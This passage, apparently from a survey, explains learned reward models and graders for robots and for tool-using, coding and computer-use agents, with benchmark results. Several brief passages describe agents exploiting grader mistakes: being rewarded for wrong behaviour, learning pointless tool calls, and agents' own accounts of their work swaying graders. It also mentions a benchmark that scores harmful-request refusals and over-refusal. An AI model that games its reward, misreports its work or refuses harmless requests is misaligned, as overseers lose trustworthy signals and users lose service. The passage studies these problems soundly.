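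Here $\sigma$ turns a difference in utility into a Bradley–Terry probability, and $C$ sets the weight of the last case. Training skips pairs with both positive and negative marks between them. If the utility rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the loss is 0.31 when the marks in between are positive and 1.31 when they are negative. Where raters marked nothing, the squared term pulls the two utilities together, so the utility stays flat while nothing important happens. The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility.

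Abramson and colleagues also tried training a model to predict the raters' marks directly and using its predictions as rewards. This simpler design improved on imitation alone, but by significantly less than the model trained on pairs of moments.

The reward model has the same architecture as the agent, plus a layer that outputs the utility. A transformer combines the image with the words, and an LSTM carries information from one time step to the next. The reward model started from the weights of the imitation-trained agent. While it learned from the marks, it also kept training on imitation and on matching images with the right words.

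During this training, the team turned about a third of the episodes into artificial failures. They paired a recording with the instruction from a different episode, or replaced the agent's words with words from another conversation. A recording of the agent delivering the duck perfectly becomes a failure if the instruction now asks for a row of yellow fruit. To get these cases right, the reward model has to check the movement against the instruction, not just recognise skilful movement.

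In live sessions, people judged 89% of the trained agent's interactions successful, which is just over 90% of the success rate for people in the same role. The agent also succeeded significantly more often than one trained only by imitation, and finished sooner.

Agents trained on hand-written rewards coped badly with requests from people. The rewards came from a program that could check the results of six simple kinds of task, such as lifting an object or naming its colour. The agents did well on those six, but poorly in a separate test with 162 situations from recorded sessions in which people had set out to challenge the agent. Raters judged these attempts afterwards, from recordings. This is limited evidence for learned rewards, because the difference could also come from what the agents practised. During reinforcement learning, the agents with hand-written rewards practised only the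 six kinds of task, while those with learned rewards practised the whole range of recorded requests.

The experiments also don't show how much the pre-trained weights contributed. Abramson and colleagues started their reward models from the imitation-trained agent and didn't compare them with reward models started from random weights. When they varied network size, they changed the agent and the reward model together.

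They worried mainly that the method was short-sighted. Raters tend to mark what is easy to judge at that moment, and every mark counts equally. If the duck is behind a row of vases, the agent has to move the vases first, but in other sessions raters may have marked the handling of unrelated objects as a mistake. An agent trained on those marks may avoid the only route to the goal. Judgements of longer stretches would reduce this problem, but there would be fewer of them to learn from.

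### The probability of one word

DeepMind's network had learned from recordings made in the same simulated house. Abramson and colleagues suggested building on models trained with internet data, which might greatly reduce the data such agents need. Other researchers have since used vision-language models to grade robots without further training. Most of these researchers want a *progress score*, an estimate from 0 to 1 of how much of the task is complete at a given moment.

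Generative Value Learning (GVL) prompts a pre-trained model with the frames of a video and has it write a progress value for each. The frames are shuffled to prevent the model from writing a rising list of numbers without using the images. This is *in-context* estimation, meaning that the model gets everything about the particular task from its prompt and its weights don't change. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) reports that GVL performs well with proprietary models such as Gemini but very poorly with open ones.

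Chen and colleagues suspected that the numbers were the problem. A model might follow a video perfectly well and still be bad at writing a consistent, correctly formatted list of values for jumbled frames. Their own method, TOPReward, needs no written numbers. The prompt contains the video so far, followed by a statement that it shows a robot completing the task. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model would answer "True":

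$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to } t, \text{instruction}).$$

If the probability rises from 0.01 at the start to 0.5 at the end, the score rises from −4.6 to −0.7. Reward models for text use the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" in a similar way. But TOPReward repeats the calculation for longer and longer prefixes of the video, so a curve with 15 points takes 15 passes through the model.

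Chen and colleagues draw the curve on a scale from 0 to 1 by setting the lowest score in each recording to 0 and the highest to 1. They can do this only once the recording is complete. The rescaling also hides failure, because even a failed attempt gets a 1 at its highest-scoring moment. They use the rescaled curve to study progress within an attempt and the raw scores to compare attempts.

The usual test is whether a model's scores rise from frame to frame in recordings of successful attempts. The rank correlation between the scores and the frame order is 1 if the scores always rise and 0 if there is no relation. The table gives results for Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot recordings from many laboratories, and ManiRewardBench, a benchmark that Chen and colleagues built from tasks on four kinds of robot.

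| Vision-language model | Method | Open X-Embodiment | ManiRewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | GVL | −0.019 | −0.003 |
| Molmo2-8B | TOPReward | 0.525 | 0.619 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GVL | 0.218 | 0.316 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | TOPReward | 0.874 | 0.942 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GVL | 0.572 | not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TOPReward | 0.430 | not reported |

With the open models, TOPReward did far better than GVL. TOPReward also differs from GVL in keeping the frames in their true order, so GVL's use of written numbers may not explain the whole gap. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, GVL did better. Chen and colleagues think this may be because Gemini's interface forces every prompt into a chat format, a format that also hurt TOPReward's results in their tests on open models.

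A score that tracked only elapsed time would get a perfect 1 on the frame-order test, so Chen and colleagues also checked whether their score depends on the instruction. For 150 successful recordings, the average score was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.19 and 0.006. Elapsed time alone would give the same score for both instructions. All these attempts had succeeded, so the 0.19 also shows that the raw score is not a percentage of the work done.

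The scores can also separate successes from failures. Chen and colleagues tested this on 279 attempts, 129 of them failures. They combined the change in the model's answer over each attempt with its answer to a direct yes-or-no question about the full video. With the 8-billion-weight Qwen model, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure about 94% of the time.

There is less evidence that TOPReward helps to train robots. Chen and colleagues collected 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks and fine-tuned a policy to imitate them, giving more weight to steps where the TOPReward score rose. This policy did better on all six tasks than one trained by ordinary imitation of the same demonstrations. Over ten attempts, with credit for partial success, the result improved from 7 to 10 for putting a doll in a box and from 2 to 3 for putting a toy car in a box. But weighting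 the steps of a demonstration is a less severe test of a reward than reinforcement learning, in which the policy can discover behaviour that the model overrates.

### Making failures out of successes

Fine-tuning a vision-language model on graded robot videos should make it a better judge, but most large collections of robot recordings consist of successful demonstrations. A model trained only on successes can learn to give every video full marks. To address this, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) created artificial examples of failure in *RoboReward*.

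Lee and colleagues first used a simulator to decide what kind of grade to collect. They trained separate reward models to grade a finished attempt as pass or fail, on a continuous progress scale, or on a five-level scale, and then trained policies on each. Policies learned more slowly from the pass-or-fail model, while the other two worked about equally well. They chose the five levels because people can apply them more consistently than a continuous scale. A 1 means no change relevant to the task, a 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, a 4 means a single minor requirement is missing, and a 5 is perfect.

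Lee and colleagues' main technique, *counterfactual relabelling*, keeps the video and changes the instruction. DeepMind had swapped instructions at random, but Lee and colleagues had language models write instructions that the video satisfies partly or not at all. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot on the stove should get partial credit for "place the pepper on the shelf", because the robot moved the pepper, and no credit for "clean the pot". Near misses train the reward model to use details that a random swap would seldom test.

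Lee and colleagues also cut successful videos short and kept the original instruction. A vision-language model checked every manufactured example against the five-level scale and rejected doubtful ones. The training set also included real successes and failures from RoboArena, a project where people test robot policies and score the results. Lee's team fine-tuned Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion weights on a total of 45,072 examples.

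The table gives the mean absolute error on a test set with human-checked grades. An error of 0.665, for example, means the model's grade was off by about two thirds of a level on average.

| Model | All datasets | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
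| Qwen3-VL 8B, without this training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.902 | 0.936 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

RoboReward 8B ranked first, but its lead over GPT-5 mini was small, and newer general models have appeared since. Errors also varied widely between datasets. On recordings of a two-armed robot from the University of Tokyo, RoboReward 8B was wrong by 1.394 levels on average. On a Stanford dataset called HYDRA, its error was 0.890, compared with 0.495 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5's error was 0.283 on one dataset and 1.366 on another. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's overall average error applies to a new robot.

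Training without the manufactured failures raised the 4-billion-weight model's benchmark error from 0.845 to 1.450, and leaving out only the shortened videos raised it to 1.075. However, Lee and colleagues manufactured many of the test examples by the same methods, so part of the gain may come from training on examples that resemble the test. On the RoboArena recordings, which show real failures, the error was 0.806 with the manufactured failures and 0.797 without them. But the model had also trained on real RoboArena failures, so manufactured ones may matter more for robots whose real failures nobody has recorded.

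Lee and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a real robot arm on two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. Either a person or a model gave each attempt a single reward at its end.

| Source of the reward | Toy monkey | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

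The person recorded only success or failure, while RoboReward could use all five levels. Human rewards still worked better, probably because they contained fewer mistakes. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the gap is only two trials on the drawer task but five on the monkey task.

In these experiments, a reward model's accuracy on held-out recordings was a good predictor of its usefulness in training. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was less accurate than RoboReward 8B and a worse source of rewards. In the simulator, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the trained policy's performance was 0.83. The relationship was weaker for Malik and colleagues' language-model benchmarks. One reason may be that the simulator comparison ranged from an untrained base model to fully trained reward models, and large differences in quality between reward models make it easier to predict which policy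 will be better.

### Comparing two videos

RoboReward grades a short episode at its end, so the grade doesn't show which step went wrong. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) wanted to give a score after every frame and to learn from failures that nobody had graded. A successful demonstration is easy to label. If it has eight frames, the labels can be 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1. A failed attempt has no obvious labels of this kind, but it is clearly worse than a successful attempt at the same task.

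Robometer is a Qwen3-VL model with 4 billion parameters and three output heads. The progress head estimates progress after each frame, and the success head estimates whether the task is complete. The comparison head takes two videos and gives the probability that one of them fulfils the instruction better. A special token follows each frame of the first video, and the progress and success heads read its representation. Causal attention limits that token to the current and earlier frames, so the model can score an attempt before it ends. The comparison head reads a token at the end of the input, which can attend to both videos.

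Robometer's comparison head evaluates the two videos in a pair together, whereas the Bradley–Terry formula uses the difference between their scores. The comparisons improve the progress scores only indirectly, by changing the representations that all three heads use. Both videos in a pair have eight frames, whatever their original length, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

The comparisons need no new human labels. Some pair a successful attempt with a failed one at the same task. Others pair videos of two different tasks with an instruction that fits only one. The rest pair a normal video with a copy in which part of the action runs backwards, so the robot appears to undo its work. The videos come from a collection of more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, together with recordings of people.

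Liang and colleagues tested each ingredient on 976 new recordings from three institutions. The first column of results gives a frame-order correlation for successful attempts. The second gives Kendall's coefficient, which measures how well the final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts. It equals the share of pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order.

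| Training | Order of frames | Ranking of attempts | Average gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| Progress labels and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| The same, with recorded failures added | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

If there are no ties, a coefficient of 0.31 means about 66% of the pairs were in the right order, and 0.64 means 82%. The frame-order correlation hardly changed. A model trained only on progress labels could follow a successful attempt almost perfectly and still give a failed one a final score only 0.08 lower on average. High frame-order correlations, including those for TOPReward, are therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise failure.

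The same study includes a network that isn't built on a vision-language model. Its ranking coefficient was 0.01, no better than chance. This fits the idea that pre-training matters, but the network also had a different design and only 500 million weights, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the starting weights.

Liang and colleagues ran a cleaner test of what Robometer's own training adds to general pre-training. They fine-tuned two models on 11,000 recordings of robot successes and failures. The model that started from Robometer reached a ranking coefficient of 0.802, while the one that started from plain Qwen3-VL reached only 0.102, below the 0.436 that Robometer had achieved before any fine-tuning. Training on forum votes played a similar role for text, but with a much smaller gain.

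Real robots also learned better from Robometer's rewards than from RoboReward's. On a one-stage task, reinforcement learning with Robometer raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, Robometer raised the rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward brought no improvement. RoboReward often gave the highest grade to unrelated behaviour, such as picking up the wrong object. Because the highest grade also ended the attempt, the robot was rewarded for the mistake and stopped early. In a separate test, policies trained on fixed recordings of mixed quality succeeded 2.4 times as often with Robometer as with the next best reward.

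Each of these figures comes from 20 trials. The comparison used the 4-billion-weight version of RoboReward, which had made larger errors than the 8-billion-weight version on RoboReward's own benchmark. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also caution in their survey of the field, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that a robot's success after training depends partly on how it explores, how the trial resets and what policy it starts from. A better policy therefore doesn't prove that the reward model tracks progress accurately.

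The two groups that compared TOPReward and Robometer reached opposite conclusions. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, TOPReward with an 8-billion-weight Qwen model had a frame-order correlation of 0.40 and a ranking coefficient of 0.13, far below Robometer's 0.94 and 0.64. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, TOPReward had the higher correlation on ManiRewardBench, 0.942 to 0.858, and was also much better at matching 20 videos to their instructions. The groups' use of different kinds of correlation explains little of the disagreement, because TOPReward's linear correlation on ManiRewardBench was also high, at 0.915. The remaining possible explanations are differences in the recordings and in the exact wording and format of the prompt, to which TOPReward is sensitive. Neither ranking is reliable until someone outside both groups runs the two systems on the same new recordings.

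### Drops and second attempts

Labels that rise steadily with time assume that every second brings the robot closer to its goal. Suppose a robot takes 20 seconds to put a bottle in a basket. It grasps the bottle after 5 seconds, drops it after 8 and grasps it again after 15. The labels are 0.25 at the first grasp, 0.4 at the drop and 0.75 at the second grasp. If the reward is the change in the score, the robot earns as much for the second in which it drops the bottle as for any other. The labels also conflict. Two pictures of the bottle standing on the table may look the same, but the one from the start has a label near 0 and the one from after the drop has a label between 0.4 and 0.75.

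Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, built a dataset for studying such cases. It contains 3,156 attempts by one type of robot either to handle parcels or to scan and store medicine bottles. In 263 of the attempts, the robot makes a mistake, such as closing its gripper on nothing or dropping an object, and then recovers. Annotators marked the stages of each task and the frames in which mistakes occur.

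From these annotations, Wang and colleagues computed labels that can fall as well as rise. Each stage of the task counts for a fixed share of the total, however long it takes, and the label rises evenly within a stage until a mistake begins. During the mistake, the label falls at the rate

$$\beta = \min\left(\alpha, \frac{v}{L}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the rate at which it was rising before, $v$ the progress at that point and $L$ the length of the mistake. The second term stops the label from going below zero. Afterwards the label rises again, at whatever rate takes it to the correct value at the end of the stage.

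For example, suppose a stage counts for 0.4 and lasts 20 seconds, so the label rises by 0.02 per second. The label reaches 0.2 after 10 seconds, then falls to 0.1 while the robot fumbles for 5 seconds. In the last 5 seconds, it has to rise by 0.06 per second to reach 0.4.

The rate at which the label falls is a convention and doesn't measure how much damage a mistake does. If annotators mark a drop that lasts one second, the label falls by only 0.02, even though the robot may have to repeat the whole stage. Still, these labels correctly decrease during a mistake, unlike labels that rise steadily.

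Wang and colleagues also built REMORA, a model that learns from these labels. It updates a small visual memory with every new frame, because a single picture can be ambiguous. For example, a gripper holding a bottle may be on its way to the scanner or coming from it. The model might then give some probability to a progress of 0.3 and some to 0.7. REMORA picks the likely value closest to its previous estimate, because averaging the two would give about 0.5, which matches neither situation. This keeps the estimate from jumping back and forth but still lets it fall after a mistake.

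On the bottle task, where 25 of the 120 test attempts contained mistakes, this rule reduced the average error to 0.033, from 0.060 when the model output the median of its probabilities. On the parcel task, where only one of 196 test attempts contained a mistake, the median did slightly better. The memory also helped modestly. On parcels, the error was 0.0149 when the model saw four moments from the last tenth of a second, 0.0114 when it saw four moments spread over three seconds, and 0.0110 with the full memory.

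The comparison model, SARM, is an earlier stage-aware system that Wang and colleagues trained on the same labels. Its average error was higher than REMORA's on both tasks, but only slightly on bottles, where it was 0.035. On that task, SARM ranked moments by progress more accurately than REMORA, with a rank correlation of 0.978 against 0.959. REMORA's clearest advantage was that its estimates were much smoother.

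Wang and colleagues tested only SARM and versions of REMORA, so the benchmark doesn't show how TOPReward, RoboReward or Robometer would handle the same mistakes. Every attempt in the dataset ends in success, so it also doesn't test whether a model can detect a mistake that can't be corrected. Wang and colleagues didn't train a robot on the scores either.

Liang and colleagues show how two of the more general systems, Robometer and RoboReward, score a robot that carries a marker towards a pen holder and drops it. Robometer's progress score rises during the approach and drops sharply when the marker falls, while RoboReward's stays high. This is a single example chosen by Robometer's developers, but it fits the model's training, which included reversed videos labelled with decreasing progress. Reversed videos are an imperfect substitute for real mistakes. A careful grasp played backwards looks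 like a careful release, and the object doesn't slip, bounce or roll away. Wang and colleagues also point out that reversed motion can be physically implausible.

Robot mistakes also cause problems for the frame-order test, which counts any fall in the score as an error, even if the robot has just dropped the object. An accurate model can therefore get a worse result than one whose score simply rises with time. Wang and colleagues avoid this by comparing the order of the scores with their own labels instead of the order of the frames.

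Coarse grades have a different weakness, which is that they can hide small improvements. Wang and colleagues note this about the scales of RoboReward and *Large Reward Models* (2026), another project that fine-tunes vision-language models to grade robots. On a five-level scale, a robot may get the same grade for missing the drawer handle by one centimetre as for missing it by ten.

Progress can be uneven even when nothing goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues mention waiting, searching and careful alignment, during which a robot may do useful work without visibly getting closer to the goal. They also describe a robot picking up several objects in turn. The first and second picks can look almost identical, so a model needs to remember how many objects the robot has placed. Robometer bases each estimate on a few frames sampled from the attempt so far, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this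 limits its memory of particular events in long tasks. Adding frames would help, but large vision-language models are already slow to run at every control step. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a small model for frequent updates and the large one only at important transitions or when the estimate is uncertain.

The model can miss some failures because the camera doesn't record the information needed to detect them. Liang and colleagues give contact forces and grasp stability as examples. A robot holding a cup too loosely can look exactly like one holding it firmly until the cup begins to slip.

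## Can a reward model grade long runs by agents that use tools and computers?

An agent that works on a computer leaves a fuller record than a robot in front of a camera. *ASTRA* (2026), a project on training agents to use tools, defines a trajectory as a list of messages that starts with standing instructions and the user's request, followed by the agent's replies, its tool calls and their results. A tool call is a structured request to another program, such as a calendar search. For agents that instead operate ordinary software with a mouse and keyboard, *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test of graders, defines the trajectory as the user's instruction, then a screenshot, the agent's reasoning and its action at every step, and a final screenshot.

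Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table for four next week, on any evening except Thursday. The agent searches for restaurants, picks one with good reviews and checks for free tables. It finds only one, on Thursday at half past seven. The agent enters the right name and number of guests, confirms, and receives a booking reference. Every tool call is valid and follows sensibly from the previous result, and the final page shows a real booking. But the run has failed because the user ruled out Thursday, and only the first message shows this.

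Averaging marks for separate qualities can hide such a failure. *ASTRA* scores seven aspects of a run, including the plan, the use of tool results and the final answer, and takes their average. Half of the mark for the final answer depends on whether it fits the request, and half on whether it summarises the run faithfully. If the booking lost only the half for fitting the request, it would score $6.5/7$, or about 0.93. *ASTRA* uses these scores for data that an agent will imitate, but for reinforcement learning it uses tasks whose results a program can check.

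### Learning to grade from manufactured failures

*ARMAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a grader for agents' runs without using human labels. Its premise is that judging whether a run met a request is usually easier than carrying out the request.

An open language model, Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, generated the training data. It was shown an environment such as an online shop, proposed a task, and attempted the task as an agent. Many attempts missed their target, so the model then described what the run had achieved, and this description became the new instruction. If the model tried to buy a lamp but bought a speaker, for example, the run could serve as a successful example of buying that speaker. To produce a failed counterpart, the model changed some of the actions, such as by clicking on a speaker with the wrong specifications.

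This gave 2,436 pairs of runs for Webshop, a simulated online shop; 4,064 for ScienceWorld, where agents carry out school science experiments described in text; and 37,885 for the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24.

The grader starts from VILA, a pre-trained vision-language model with 3 billion weights. Chen and colleagues added a linear layer that turns the last layer's representation into one score for the instruction and the full history of actions and observations. They trained the grader with the Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the difference between the scores of the successful and the failed run in each pair. They also tried training it to output 1 for success and 0 for failure, but this did worse in all their comparisons.

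The grader then guides an agent without changing the agent's weights. In the simplest method, the agent makes several attempts and the grader picks the one with the highest score. Monte Carlo tree search instead builds a tree of possible action sequences. It records each branch's visit count and highest predicted score, then explores branches with high scores or few visits. The table compares both methods with an agent that makes one attempt, always taking its most likely action.

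| Agent | Method | Webshop | ScienceWorld, new tasks | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70B | one attempt | 50.4 | 55.1 | 6.0 |
| Llama, 70B | best attempt | 62.0 | 57.0 | 19.0 |
| Llama, 70B | tree search | 66.8 | 55.9 | 24.0 |
| Phi, 3.8B | one attempt | 42.4 | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| Phi, 3.8B | best attempt | 52.1 | 17.0 | 9.0 |
| Phi, 3.8B | tree search | 53.7 | 24.3 | 10.0 |

The grader could choose among up to ten runs, or a hundred in the Game of 24, so part of the gain comes from the extra attempts. On familiar ScienceWorld tasks, tree search with the trained grader raised the Phi agent's score from 9.6 to 28.3. With an ordinary 70-billion-weight Llama model prompted to grade instead, the score reached 26.5. The search therefore accounted for most of the improvement, although the trained grader did slightly better and is about a twentieth the size of the Llama model.

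Chen and colleagues also report that the method works with little data, but their results with the strongest agent don't support this. When the grader was trained on a twenty-fifth of the ScienceWorld pairs, or about 160, the 70-billion-weight Llama agent scored 50.6 on familiar tasks using the grader's choices, below the 57.2 it scored with a single attempt and no grader. Scores also depended on the grader's base model. With all the data, the same agent scored 61.2 with a grader built on the 13-billion-weight version of VILA, but only 44.3 with one built on LLaVA, an older model of the same size.

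Using a grader during search lets the user change the goal without new training. When Chen and colleagues subtracted the product's price from the grader's score in Webshop, the average price of the products that tree search found fell from 97.9 to 69.0 dollars, and the task score fell from 66.8 to 62.4.

### Graders for software repairs

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a grader for much longer runs, in which an agent explores a code repository, edits files and submits a repair. They started from a Qwen3 language model with 30 billion weights, of which it uses 3 billion at a time. The grader reads the whole run and gives a probability to each of two answers, YES for a solved problem and NO for an unsolved one. The score is

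$$s = \frac{p(\text{YES})}{p(\text{YES}) + p(\text{NO})}.$$

The training labels came from unit tests, small programs that check whether code behaves as intended. Each test failed on the original code and should pass after a correct repair. Once trained, the grader doesn't need to run any code.

Shum and colleagues had the reward model choose among 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. This raised the success rate of the agent Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0%, and that of the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. With the stronger agent, two older methods that select attempts by running tests reached 65.0% and 67.6%, so one did worse than a single attempt and the other slightly better.

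They also used the score in reinforcement learning, together with the unit tests:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the repair passes the tests} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent doesn't finish} \\ s & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Since $s$ lies between 0 and 1, a failed run can't get a higher reward than a successful one. The tests determine which runs succeeded, and the grader distinguishes between runs with the same test result. This helps when every attempt at a task fails, because the tests alone would give the agent nothing to learn from.

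An agent trained on both the tests and the grader solved 54.8% of the tasks, compared with 51.8% for one trained on tests alone, a difference of about 15 tasks. The combined reward also did best on four other benchmarks, by one to three points. An agent trained on the grader alone improved faster at first but levelled off sooner, probably because it was also learning from the grader's mistakes.

A grader that chooses well among attempts can still be harmful in training. Shum and colleagues compared two early graders that improved the choice among attempts by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Training with rewards from the first led to steady progress, while training with the second became unstable and collapsed. Choosing among attempts depends only on which run gets the highest score, but in training every score affects the agent. The second grader was worse at separating successes from failures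 overall, and its scores were poorly *calibrated*, meaning they didn't match the actual chance of success. Runs that score 0.9 should succeed about 90% of the time. If they succeed only 60% of the time, the agent receives too much reward for them.

More training data improved calibration. The average gap between score and success rate was 0.481 for a grader trained on 500 runs, about seven times the gap for one trained on 100,000. Graders trained on fewer than 5,000 runs sometimes picked worse runs when they had more attempts to choose from, because each attempt is another chance for a bad run to get a mistakenly high score.

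### Choosing the better of two runs

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tested existing graders on Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair have the same tools and the same request, and the grader has to pick the better one. Guessing would score 50%. The pairs cover four kinds of situation:

- The user asks for something harmful, and the agent should refuse without refusing harmless requests as well.
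- The available tools are irrelevant or missing, and the agent should admit this instead of inventing a result.
- The task needs a plan with several steps, sometimes while the user changes the requirements.
- A tool fails, and the agent should find out why and try something different.

About 70% of the runs came from agents working normally. Wang and colleagues made the rest by introducing errors, such as a dropped requirement or a slightly wrong budget. They matched the runs for length and style so that a grader couldn't simply prefer the longer or tidier one. Three language models scored each run to set the labels, and a further check removed doubtful pairs. Two people then judged 291 pairs and mostly agreed with each other.

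The table gives the percentage of correct choices for some of the graders. The first two are reward models with a scalar head, which score each run separately. The others are general language models, which read both runs together and judge each pair twice, once in each order.

| Grader | Average | Hard planning, several user turns | Tool failures | Refusals | Irrelevant or missing tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
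| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 69.2 | 65.0 | 69.8 | 58.5 | 66.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | 66.5 | 61.4 | 75.4 | 56.9 | 65.5 |
| Qwen-Plus | 70.0 | 68.8 | 73.8 | 55.9 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 69.1 | 47.5 | 67.3 | 78.4 | 75.6 |
| GPT-5 | 68.5 | 45.8 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.7 |

Qwen-Plus had the highest average score, but no grader was good at everything. GPT-5 was the best judge of refusals but did slightly worse than guessing on the hard planning tasks. These two categories contain only 51 and 73 pairs, so small differences in their scores mean little. Companies have released much stronger models since, so the scores may understate what current graders can do.

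The Thursday booking resembles a common mistake in these tests. When a user changed a request midway, weak graders often preferred the run that completed the original plan. Graders also tended to prefer unnecessary tool calls to a correct direct answer, and to give credit for repeating a failed call unchanged. An agent trained on such scores could learn to make pointless calls.

### Judging from screenshots

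*CUARewardBench* covers agents that operate desktop software such as spreadsheets, browsers and image editors. Annotators labelled 272 runs as successes or failures and 346 single steps as good or bad. The best single grader, the open vision-language model GLM-4.5V, judged 80% to 82% of the runs correctly, depending on the prompt, but only 67% to 68% of the steps. The steps were hard partly because the annotators deliberately looked for bad actions that seemed reasonable and good ones that weren't obvious.

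Seeing what happened after a step helped the grader, GLM-4.5V, catch bad steps, but it also recognised fewer good ones. When it saw the run only up to that step, it recognised 89% of the good steps and 45% of the bad ones. When it saw the whole run, it recognised 66% of the good steps and 68% of the bad ones. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so the later screenshots may not explain the whole change.

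The benchmark's developers examined 53 of the model's mistakes in judging whole runs:

| Kind of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35.8% | It saw that the agent had set the decimal separator correctly, then argued itself out of this conclusion |
| Reading the screen | 30.2% | It missed that the last few characters of a line weren't struck through |
| Recognising actions | 17.0% | It overlooked that the agent had clicked "OK" |
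| Knowledge of software | 15.1% | It accepted magnifying the whole screen when the user wanted larger text |
| Evidence not on screen | 1.9% | It couldn't tell whether an image file was under 600 kilobytes |

Combining three graders was more reliable when a verdict required all three to agree. About 90% of the runs this combination accepted were real successes, and 93% of those it rejected were real failures. But the graders disagreed on roughly a third of the runs and on more than half of the individual steps. The developers haven't tested whether an agent learns well from only the runs on which the graders agree.

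Newer graders wrongly mark fewer runs as successful. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Universal Verifier, which prompts GPT-5.2 through a series of steps instead of training a new network. It first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence what counts as success. It then looks for evidence on each criterion and gives both a score for how well the agent worked and a verdict on whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but reaches a login page it has no password for can get full marks for its work, but the task still counts as a failure.

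On two sets of web tasks, the Universal Verifier accepted 1% and 8% of the failed runs. WebVoyager, an older grader based on GPT-4o, accepted 45% and 60%. Upgrading WebVoyager to GPT-5.2 lowered these figures to 10% and 28%, so the better model accounts for much of the gap between the two graders, but not all of it. The Universal Verifier also rejected about a third of the successful runs in each set. On the second set, it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another.

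Even a low rate of false acceptance matters when an agent usually fails. Suppose 20 of 100 runs succeed. At its error rates on the second set, the Universal Verifier would accept about 14 of the successes and 6 of the failures, so almost a third of the accepted runs would be bad examples. The original WebVoyager grader would accept about 18 successes and 48 failures.

Results in 2026 vary widely with the tasks. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a language model that checked whether the final screen matched the task agreed with people on 87 of 100 runs. The grader in *CUA-Universe* (2026) did much better on that project's own tasks, which covered 16 applications. People confirmed full success in 475 of the 480 runs it accepted and found that it had wrongly rejected 25 of 480 others. Neither result shows how the grader would do on another project's tasks.

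### Long runs and missing evidence

Shum and colleagues measured how much of a run their grader needs to read by limiting the number of tokens it could take in and having it choose among 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max.

| Limit in tokens | Runs that fit | Success rate of the chosen attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
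| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

A single attempt succeeded 67.0% of the time, so a grader limited to 32,000 tokens was almost useless here. Earlier graders for software agents usually had that limit.

A run that fits within the limit can still be too long to judge well. On Plan-RewardBench, accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several graders did worse than guessing. No single run in the benchmark is longer than about 30,000 tokens, so the longest inputs contain two runs. Reward models that scored the runs separately declined more gradually. The sharp drop is therefore evidence about comparing two runs at once, and scoring each run separately may avoid it. The benchmark also doesn't test the longest runs. Its runs average between about 1,200 and 6,600 tokens, while seven in eight of the software runs that Shum and colleagues graded were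 longer than 32,000.

Screenshots take up a lot of space, so many graders read only some of them. WebVoyager keeps only the last 30 by default, so it could miss an early screen where the agent signed the user up for a paid service. The Universal Verifier instead rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and keeps the most relevant ones for each. A separate pass looks for side effects that nobody asked for, such as an extra item in the shopping basket. An agent's account of its work can also sway a grader, so the Universal Verifier gives screenshots more weight than the agent's claims.

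Choosing screenshots better doesn't help if none of them contains the answer. In the compressed image example, the agent had succeeded, but the file's size never appeared on screen. A short program could have read it from disk.

### When a program can check the result

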